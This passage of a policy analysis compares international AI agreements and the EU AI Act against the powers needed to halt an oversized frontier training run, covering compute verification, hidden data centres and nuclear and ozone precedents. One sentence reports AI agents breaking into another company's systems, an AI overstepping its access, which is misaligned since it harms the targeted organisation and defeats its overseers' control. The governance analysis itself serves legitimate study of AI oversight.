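The arrangement also depends heavily on the two leaders. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and the Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue after the last change of president. Permanent staff and written rules would give the channel a better chance of surviving the next change.

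## What each agreement could do about a prohibited training run

Suppose a company begins a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the largest public estimate for any model as of September 2025. That is 500 times the cap in MIRI's draft agreement and about a hundred times Scher and colleagues' figure for gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for download. Both treaty drafts would forbid the run, but the cap of 10²⁷ in Keep the Future Human would allow it.

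With 100,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their capacity, the run would take about five months:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days

The training run would pass MIRI's cap in its first seven hours, leaving months for someone to intervene. That person would have to learn of the run, be able to inspect it, and have the right to order a halt that is binding on the company. We also assume that nothing goes wrong during training, since other rules would apply to an accident.

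### A company in the United States

No international agreement would require an American company to tell anyone about the run. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention, but the convention is not in force and excludes research on unreleased systems. The UN's scientific panel could ask about the run, but the company would not have to answer.

The company may have made its own promises, but the Seoul pledge lets it judge the risks itself, and the Paris Call's means of interruption apply to models already in operation.

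US state law might produce some information about the run. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. They must also report serious incidents, but a run that goes to plan is not an incident. For the same reason, the US government would have nothing to report through its incident channel with China, even if it knew about the run.

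None of these agreements would let a foreign official inspect the data centre or order a halt. Under powers that long predate AI, the UN Security Council could in principle demand that the United States stop the run, but the United States could veto the demand. Other governments could protest or restrict trade, but they could do that without these agreements.

### A company in China

Fewer of the agreements apply to a Chinese company. China has not signed the Council of Europe convention, and the summit declarations it endorsed do not restrict training. A developer that signed the Seoul pledge, as Zhipu did, would be held only to thresholds it set itself.

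The Chinese government might know a lot about the run, and might well be able to stop it, but it would not have to tell anyone abroad. If American intelligence noticed the data centre, the United States could raise it in the AI dialogue. China could reply that the chips were only running existing models, but the two governments would have no agreed way for American officials to check this, or for China to prove it if it were true. China could also veto any Security Council demand.

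### A company in an EU state

A company in the EU would face obligations, nearly all of them from EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses a systemic risk, such as a serious threat to public health or security across the EU. The run in this example uses 50 times that much compute.

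#### What EU law can do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to estimate their total training compute before the main run starts. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's online edition, requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold.

The notice would contain little more than 5.0 × 10²⁶ and an explanation of how the company calculated it. If the company started training as soon as it had its estimate and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it would finish about a tenth of the run before the Commission knew about it. The Commission could not refuse permission, because the company does not need any. But the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders might eventually learn of this one.

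In the same edition, *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and other information. *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, or have independent experts do so. Neither article gives anyone the right to enter a data centre. An evaluator with access to the model would probably learn more than a visitor to the building, but would not discover a second, undeclared model.

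Article 93 comes closest to giving the Commission power to halt the run. The Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures concern the model's availability on the market rather than its training. It may also ask for "mitigation measures" if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. These could arguably include a pause in training, though the article does not mention one. The Commission would first need evidence from an evaluation, whereas an authority enforcing a compute cap could act on the size of the run alone.

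*Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a company that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. A start-up with little revenue would risk only €15 million, while the chips for this run would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The Commission must hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel the fine afterwards.

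The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and can use its formal powers if talks are not enough. National regulators cannot enforce these duties themselves, though they can ask the AI Office to obtain information for them.

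#### Whether the Act applies during training

All this depends on whether the Act covers a model before its release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market or in service. Pistillo finds it unclear whether this exempts all development, including the main training run, or only parts of it, such as early experiments. The European Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and expects companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

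A company that never intended to release the model would have a better case for exemption. Companies already use models internally before release; OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company used only to design its successor might meet neither condition, although Scher and colleagues regard automated AI research as a fast route to superintelligence. Pistillo gives several arguments for applying the Act to internal use, but concludes that the question is open.

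#### What the international agreements add

The Council of Europe convention is not yet in force, so it adds nothing to these powers for now. Once in force, it would require the EU to report on what it had done about AI, and other parties could object if the EU abandoned its protections. That could help preserve some of the AI Act, but not the rules on training, which the EU could repeal without breaching the convention because the convention excludes research. Any enforcement against a company would still come from the AI Act.

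EU law reaches some companies that the agreements do not. An American or Chinese company that places its model on the EU market has the same duty to notify the Commission as a European one. The Commission might then be the only foreign authority with a legal right to be told about the run. A company could avoid the duty by staying out of the EU market, and a military project would fall outside the Act.

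### The agreements against the seven powers

In the table, "aim" means that a text asks for the power or asks states to consider creating it. "Excluded" means that a clause rules the power out, and "absent" means that no clause provides for it. No cell has the fourth possible mark, "granted". The table omits the companies' pledge from Seoul because states did not make it.

| Agreement | Binding limits | Hardware register | Inspection | Approval before training | Orders to halt | Penalties that reach non-members | Decisions no state can block |
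|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Excluded | Absent | Absent | Excluded | Excluded | Absent | Absent |
| UN scientific panel | Excluded | Absent | Absent | Excluded | Excluded | Absent | Absent |
| UN global dialogue | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul ministers' statement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
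| Other summit declarations | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Finland–Norway call | Absent | Absent | Aim | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Call | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bridgetown call | Absent | Absent | Aim | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| United States–China arrangements | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

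Several entries in the table were hard to decide. For example, the Council of Europe convention's exception for testing might require a government to act on a dangerous test during training, but not on the training itself.

The UN panel's findings bind nobody, whereas exit plans need decisions that developers must obey even if a government objects. A generous reader could still mark the panel's last cell as granted, because no government can veto its findings and the General Assembly appointed its members over American objections. The panel's mandate to analyse existing research comes close to excluding inspection, though a company could still invite the panel's members into a laboratory.

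The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds could have led to limits, and the means of interrupting a system in the Paris Call could help a developer obey an order to halt, but neither text gives anyone the power to set limits or order a halt. Listing two aims in the inspection column is generous, because purely national checks could satisfy both texts.

### How binding, how precise and how much is delegated

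Agreements can be compared by the powers they grant and by their legal strength. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three measures of legal strength. *Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds states. *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines what states must do. *Delegation* is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make new rules.

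Each measure is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The AI texts compare roughly as follows.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | High | High | High, subject to two vetoes |
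| EU AI Act | High | Fairly high | High |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | High | Low | Low |
| UN resolution on the panel and dialogue | Low | High on procedure, low on AI | Low |
| Summit declarations and 2026 calls | Low | Low | Low |
| United States–China arrangements | Low, as far as is public | Low | None |

The convention stands out because it is binding. It belongs to the same class as an older Council of Europe treaty on national minorities, which Abbott and colleagues describe as binding but vague, with little delegation. Even binding duties can be soft if a treaty qualifies them, and the AI convention often does this with phrases such as "as appropriate".

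The international agreements all delegate little authority, which makes their vagueness more serious. A vague rule can work well if a strong court or agency interprets it, as American courts have done with the Sherman Act's broad ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade. Most international bodies have no such authority, so the states and companies governed by a vague rule usually decide for themselves what it means. Under the convention, for example, each government would judge whether its own measures against AI risks were sufficient.

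A compute cap, however precise, would also need to delegate authority to inspectors, because governments cannot tell from a distance what the chips in a data centre are computing. The test ban could do without inspectors because governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away.

Abbott and colleagues make clear that the three measures don't cover how strict a rule is. The AI Act rates high on all three, yet it allows a company to complete this training run if it notifies the Commission and manages the risks. A binding and precise treaty with its own court could likewise require only a notice. The comparison therefore also needs the list of powers.

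### Whether the yardstick is fair

Critics could object that this comparison faults agreements for not doing what they weren't designed to do. The Council of Europe wrote its convention to protect people from abuses of AI, and the UN created its panel to tell governments what scientists know. MIRI's plan could look just as bad if judged by the convention's purpose, since a cap on training does nothing for someone wrongly denied welfare benefits by an AI system.

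The list of powers also comes from people who believe that nobody can yet control superintelligence. A government that rejects this belief has no reason to see a missing power as a gap. The table may also exaggerate the gap, because the seven powers depend on one another. If states decide not to limit development, inspectors have little to verify and there is no breach to penalise, so that one political choice accounts for most of a row in the table.

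A stronger agreement is not always better. Abbott and colleagues do not regard more binding, precise or delegated rules as inherently superior, and they note that softer arrangements may best accommodate states with different interests. A panel that could stop a company's training run would have to defend its findings against that company and its government. Governments might then trust the panel's science less, and Bengio kept the science separate from recommendations partly for this reason.

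These are good reasons not to call the convention or the panel a failure based on this table. But the comparison still shows whether any authority could stop the run today, whatever the agreements were meant to do. Someone who hears that the world has a binding AI treaty, a UN panel and a hotline between the two leading powers might reasonably assume that one of them could stop it.

The objection is also much weaker for the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Finland–Norway call. They all directly address severe risks from frontier models, so it is fair to ask what they would let anyone do about such a risk.

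Some of these bodies could have been given more authority, even with their modest purposes. The EU's scientific panel on AI, for example, can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if the panel needs it for its work. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a company that withholds the information risks a fine. The UN panel could have had a similar right to information and still left every decision about training to governments.

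## Why states left these powers out

There are seven plausible explanations for the missing powers. The agreements differ in their members, dates and purposes, so one can test each explanation by asking which texts should be stronger if it were right.

| Explanation | What the agreements should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rivalry between the United States and China | Weak where both took part, stronger where one was absent |
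| Secrecy | Exemptions for military, intelligence and unreleased commercial systems |
| Economic gain and company influence | Exemptions that the countries or companies earning most from AI asked for |
| Doubt about the size of the risk | Stronger texts from governments that accept the danger |
| Developing countries' priority on access | Stronger texts where these countries had little say |
| Decision by consensus | Stronger texts where a majority could decide or unwilling states stayed away |
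| Immature verification | Checks that already work, but none that need new technology |

More than one of these explanations may be right, and they may account for different gaps. Governments' own statements are a natural place to start, though governments may leave out embarrassing reasons.

### What governments say about a global regulator

The American position is the clearest. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. An automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records two of his reasons. He considered "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that endangers progress,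 and he thought overregulation would make tyrannical uses of AI more likely.

The Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, at a briefing France called during its presidency. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

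Kratsios held to his position, saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He told the members that they could not govern a technology they did not understand, and should share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

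China takes nearly the opposite position. In 2025 its vice foreign minister supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At the 2026 meeting, Ambassador Fu Cong called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. But the reported statements do not mention foreign inspectors or a limit on Chinese training runs. China gives up little by supporting UN governance while the United States refuses it, so nobody knows how much oversight China would accept.

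Britain wants common rules but has not said who would enforce them. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave safety to companies and needed to see what they were doing. He said Britain was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

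France went further, with Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urging countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia, which like France has a veto in the Security Council, wanted each state to decide on its own controls and wanted any dialogue to proceed by consensus.

India has put more emphasis on access. At the Paris summit in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi supported global efforts on governance and standards, but said governance also meant access for all, especially in the Global South. India did not join the Finland–Norway call when it was launched.

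The American position was less hostile before 2025. At a 2024 Security Council meeting on AI chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). The Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Council of Europe convention date from that period, and none grants any of the seven powers. President Trump's dislike of global governance therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

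### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China talk like rivals over AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. The next day, Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Rivals may agree to warn each other about incidents, as these two did that week, but each has a strong reason to refuse a limit that the other might evade.

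The Council of Europe convention is the best evidence against this explanation. It has the same gaps even though China did not negotiate it. American negotiators might have been reluctant to restrict their own companies while Chinese ones remained free, but the known reasons for the gaps are American domestic law, the division of powers within the EU and a wish not to stifle innovation.

Even countries with no chance of winning the AI race left limits out of the texts they wrote themselves. Rivalry does not explain this, though it can explain why neither superpower accepts limits.

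### Secrecy about military and commercial systems

Secrecy better explains the exemptions. The convention, the UN resolution and the Bridgetown summit all left out military uses of AI. They had different members and purposes, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

States have reason to worry about what inspections would expose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military site complies with a cap also learns the site's size.

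Although the United States has many of the most advanced AI systems to protect, it wanted the convention to cover national security more widely than the Europeans did. It may have been willing because the convention gives nobody a right to enter its facilities. A government can accept a duty to respect human rights in its intelligence work more easily than it can admit foreign inspectors.

Secrecy also doesn't explain why the instruments leave out these powers over civilian AI. States could have exempted every military site and still required notice of large commercial training runs, as EU law does. The recorded argument for the convention's research clause was about innovation, so trade secrets don't seem to have been the main obstacle.

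### Economic gain and company influence

Governments that hope to profit from AI may not need companies to persuade them to leave these powers out. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Council of Europe's ministers had asked for a convention conducive to innovation. France announced huge investments at the same summit where frontier risk almost disappeared from the declaration.

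There is less evidence that companies kept these powers out. Their attendance at the convention talks fell once American companies no longer expected new rules. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to stop work on a model in extreme cases, but no government there promised to require it.

At the Council in 2026, company leaders asked for more international action than the American government would accept. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and rapid incident reporting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for verification and common tests.

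These speeches are weak evidence of what companies tell governments in private. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* notes that some observers suspect large companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The reported requests also do not include the powers in exit plans. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make its releases safe, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

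Companies also want different things. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that the biggest risk was an unequal distribution of powerful AI. He defended open models and warned against "fear-based narratives". A company that depends on others releasing their models has a clear interest in opposing strict limits on those models.

On this evidence, governments' own hopes for growth explain more than lobbying does. They explain the research clause and the change of subject in Paris particularly well. They explain the Finland–Norway call less well, since few of its signatories have a frontier company to protect.

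### Doubt about the size of the risk

The American government fits this explanation. Trump has mocked the idea that AI could "kill us all", and a leader who believes the danger is invented has no reason to give anything up to protect against it.

Other governments have accepted the danger but have not created the powers. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2025, Russia's representative told the Council that an AI race without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity. A year later, Russia still insisted on national controls.

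The American rejection of global governance hardly changed between the two Council meetings, although new evidence of danger had appeared. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio asked the members to plan for several possible outcomes, including loss of control, "even if their probability is small". By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The United States agreed to the incident channel with China that week, so the new evidence may have had some effect, but that measure did not restrict American developers.

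More plausibly, a government may accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think it too unlikely, or too far off, to justify foreign inspectors today. Stubb and Støre's call fits this view fairly well, since neither asked for a halt.

### Developing countries' priority on access

Developing countries have good reasons to discuss access first. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Pakistan's defence minister said AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly. Such concerns are a large part of why the New Delhi declaration and the Geneva dialogue were mainly about sharing AI.

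None of this shows that these countries opposed controls. At the same Council meeting, Panama's foreign minister called for independent audits and an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted global governance to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Kenya later joined the Finland–Norway call, and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit.

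The priorities of developing countries can hardly explain the convention's gaps either, because the United States and the European Commission dominated its negotiations.

A permanent cap on training could cause conflict later, because it would keep countries that are behind from developing their own frontier models. MIRI's draft offers members supervised access to chips in return, but a country that wants its own AI industry may not consider that enough. Nobody has tested the offer in a negotiation.

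### Consensus, and the price of more members

The UN's work on cybersecurity shows how slow consensus can be. Its first group of government experts on the subject met in 2004, and a later group agreed on 11 norms in 2015. Two decades after the first meeting, the norms are still voluntary. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* similarly argues that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus.

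A formal consensus rule is only part of the problem, though. The General Assembly outvoted the United States when it appointed the panel's members. The United States had no vote in the convention talks, yet it obtained much of what it wanted because the other negotiators needed its signature and it could decline to join.

#### Depth against membership

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Most states keep a shallow treaty because they would have done the same anyway. States have more to gain from cheating on a deep treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement.

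*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) connects a treaty's depth to its membership. If a treaty has to include reluctant states from the start, the other members can go only about as far as the reluctant ones will accept.

Suppose five countries negotiate a cut in risky AI training. Country A will accept a cut of up to 10%, B up to 20%, and C, D and E up to 60%. Every member makes the same cut, and any country that finds it too large stays out.

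| Cut by each member | Members | Total cut if each country does 20% of the training | Total cut if A does 75%, B 15%, and C, D and E 10% together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All five | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | B, C, D, E | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | C, D, E | 36% | 6% |

With equal shares, C, D and E do 60% of the training, so cutting theirs by 60% reduces the total by 36%. In that case, a small, deep treaty is much better than a broad, shallow one. The last column instead uses the UN panel's estimates of the American and Chinese shares of the largest AI supercomputers. With those shares, the shallow treaty with everyone does best, but 90% of the training still continues.

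The numbers in the table understate how hard it would be to secure an exit from AI risk, because a single country outside the treaty could still build an uncontrollable system.

#### How well the trade-off fits

The summit declarations roughly fit the theory. The Bletchley declaration had the support of 28 countries and clearly stated the danger, while the New Delhi declaration had the support of 89 and did not mention risk. The convention's negotiators also accepted weaker commitments to attract more members, but so far they have obtained mostly signatures rather than ratifications.

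The Finland–Norway call is harder to explain, because the unwilling states stayed away and its first 20 countries could have agreed on strict rules among themselves. They asked only for common testing and a possible institution. The last column of the table suggests why, since strict rules for countries that train few frontier models would achieve little. Stubb also wanted other countries to be able to join later. The two superpowers can therefore weaken a text by staying away, so their rivalry indirectly affects even agreements that neither signed.

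### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States proposed an authority far stronger than any of today's AI agreements. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, wanted an international body to own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a weapon, and to license and inspect other nuclear work. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no veto could protect them. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The plan contained most of the seven powers.

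On 30 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. An atomic authority without the Soviet Union could not have prevented an arms race, so the ten votes achieved almost nothing. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Several of the explanations did not apply to this episode, which helps separate them. Hiroshima had removed any doubt about what the technology could do, there was no commercial nuclear industry to lobby against controls, and a large majority supported a deep agreement. Rivalry and secrecy were still enough to defeat it. The Soviet government did not want foreigners managing or inspecting its industry, and it refused to give up its veto. It also wanted the United States to destroy its existing bombs before controls were introduced.

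The Baruch Plan's failure is only one case, so it cannot show that rivals will always refuse such powers. Baruch had also made an earlier American plan stricter by adding punishments that no state could veto, and historians disagree about whether he expected the Soviet Union to accept.

In 1946 the United States led in nuclear technology and proposed an international authority, which the Soviet Union refused partly because it feared the rules would preserve the American lead. Today the United States leads in AI and refuses such an authority, while China supports UN governance in general terms. If a proposal included inspectors and a cap, China might raise the same objections the Soviet Union did.

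### What inspectors could verify now

A treaty can be unenforceable for technical reasons even if everyone wants it. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that countries that do not trust each other need verifiable agreements, and that verification requires technical advances, as it did for nuclear weapons.

An inspector can tell power station fuel from bomb material by how highly the uranium is enriched. AI is harder to inspect in this respect because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, the chips in a data centre show no physical trace of whether they are doing a permitted calculation. But many useful checks do not depend on telling permitted calculations from prohibited ones.

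| What an inspector wants to know | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips at a declared site | Inspectors can count and identify them now |
| Location of a very large data centre | Satellites find most of them, unless the owner hides the site well |
| Whether a developer announced a large run before renting chips | Cloud companies could check this now |
| What the chips are computing, without revealing secrets | Partly possible now; a reliable check between rival states needs new hardware |
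| Location of small hidden sites | No reliable method |
| How a finished model will behave | No reliable method |

#### Declared sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspections and continuous monitoring can confirm the number and type of chips at a site. That would be enough to rule out sites too small for a large training run. The method weakens if developers learn to spread one run across many small sites.

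At larger sites, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that owners could add to existing chips. These devices measure how much electricity and data the chips use, but cannot reveal what the chips are calculating. Some recent chips can run a test on a private model and show the evaluator only the result, though this is probably not secure against every government.

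Better checks would have to be built into the chips. Experts disagree widely about whether this can work between states. The most optimistic estimate in the board's brief is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is "total impossibility".

In the meantime, inspectors can take the cruder step of switching off the power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this reliable even where monitoring fails, because every known chip would be in a controlled building. Better technology would let hospitals and businesses keep using chips that inspectors would otherwise have to turn off. Until it matures, a strict agreement will be more expensive and less popular, but enforcing one at declared sites is still possible.

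#### Hidden sites

Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a data centre doesn't always reveal where it is. One satellite study found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building, whereas one with 1,000 can use the same kind as a hotel or hospital. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner hides it.

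How much this matters depends on the limit. Running at 40% of capacity, 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit in three days but would take about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in Keep the Future Human.

Inspectors could already enforce a high cap fairly well against sites that are not carefully hidden. A well-hidden site with 100,000 chips would be a more serious problem because it could reach the cap in less than ten months. As algorithms improve, governments would also eventually have to lower the cap, which would make it harder to enforce.

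### Is immature verification a cause or a justification?

Technology is probably not the main obstacle, because governments haven't adopted even the checks that already work. None of the agreements requires advance notice of a large training run, although the UN Scientific Advisory Board described a system for this in June 2025. A developer would notify its government or an international body, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before giving access. The board judged this technologically feasible but warned of political obstacles.

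The brief appeared two months before the General Assembly adopted its resolution on the panel and dialogue. None of the later drafts mentions such notices, though this is partly because the resolution's purpose was modest.

Governments have not relied much on the technical excuse either. Neither the American nor the Chinese speaker at the Council in 2025 named verification as an obstacle, although Bengio had just raised it and referred members to the board's brief. Kratsios objected to centralised control. His later remark about governing a technology one does not understand comes closer to a technical argument, but counting chips does not require understanding how a model works.

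Weak verification can also be an argument for giving an international authority more power, and the atomic planners of 1946 treated it as one. The American report that preceded Baruch's proposal found that inspection alone could not keep national nuclear programmes peaceful. It therefore recommended that an international authority own the dangerous facilities.

Immature verification more convincingly explains why states left out the strictest limits. The United States and China would each be foolish to accept a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP if the other could break it in a hidden building. Diplomats may know this and never propose such a cap, in which case the drafts would contain no record of it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states could combine up to six independent layers of checks, but would need further research and infrastructure before they could trust the technical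 ones. The paper recommends funding, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

Political resistance blocks weaker measures before technical limits do. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical limits and acknowledged that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement sooner. A government might well be sincere in citing immature technology as its reason for refusing a secret-proof chip, but that reason would be hard to believe if it refused to let inspectors count the chips in a data centre it had already declared.

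## Whether the existing agreements can grow into an authority

The missing powers might still come later. A government that refuses inspectors today may join a treaty with few duties, send delegates to its meetings and read the same scientific reports as everyone else. If it later becomes more worried, negotiators only have to add the powers, because the meetings, staff and legal framework already exist. This is the usual argument for a framework convention. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Maas and Villalobos recommend one for AI because a separate treaty on each issue could fragment the law. Cass-Beggs and others have proposed a version with nine possible protocols.

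The American government takes seriously the possibility that the existing agreements could grow into an authority, and it opposes this. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". International rules on the ozone layer, nuclear energy and the climate all began weak but developed very differently.

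### The ozone treaties

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to cooperate on research, but negotiators could not agree on limits for CFCs. They agreed to keep negotiating a protocol on CFCs and hoped to finish in 1987.

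The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 bound members to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and penalized non-members by restricting CFC trade with them. A two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for every member if it accounted for at least half of the members' consumption, so no single state could block a tighter limit. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use and created a fund to help developing countries comply.

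Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. This alarmed the public, though strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole came only after negotiators had finished the protocol. Substitutes mattered at least as much as this alarm. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays, and it pressed other countries to accept limits too.

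*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. It notes that AI develops faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

Frontier AI also lacks a good substitute. Refrigerator manufacturers could replace CFCs with another gas that cooled. The general ability that customers and governments want from frontier AI is also the source of its danger. Specialised systems could replace it for some medical or scientific work, but not for a government that wants an advantage over its rivals in every field.

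### Nuclear inspections

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It had to promote nuclear energy as well as check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

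The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went much further by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the treaty contains the commitments and the IAEA checks that members keep them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments believed so strongly in the nuclear danger that they accepted inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries, and in 1967 they proposed identical treaty drafts.

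After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had violated the treaty by secretly enriching uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. The next step came in May 1997, when the IAEA's governing board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. It applies only to states that accept it.

#### What AI could copy

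The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and did not require them to accept inspections. A similar bargain on AI would let the United States and China continue while stopping everyone else. They might find that attractive, but the danger would remain where most of the computing power is. An exit requires both countries to restrain themselves, which is much harder than jointly restraining others.

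The discovery in Iraq led to reform because Iraq had broken a rule. A government that hid a frontier training run today would break no international rule, so exposing the run would cause less of a scandal. This is a good reason to adopt a narrow binding rule early. Even a duty to announce large training runs would make hiding one a violation that other states could expose.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that states agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from frontier AI, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA failed anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers the last point by citing assessments that the agency has been remarkably successful, and 178 countries belong to it. Although software is intangible, inspectors could count chips. The lack of agreement about the danger is harder to answer. Critics cited in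 *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) add that AI may develop faster than institutions can respond.

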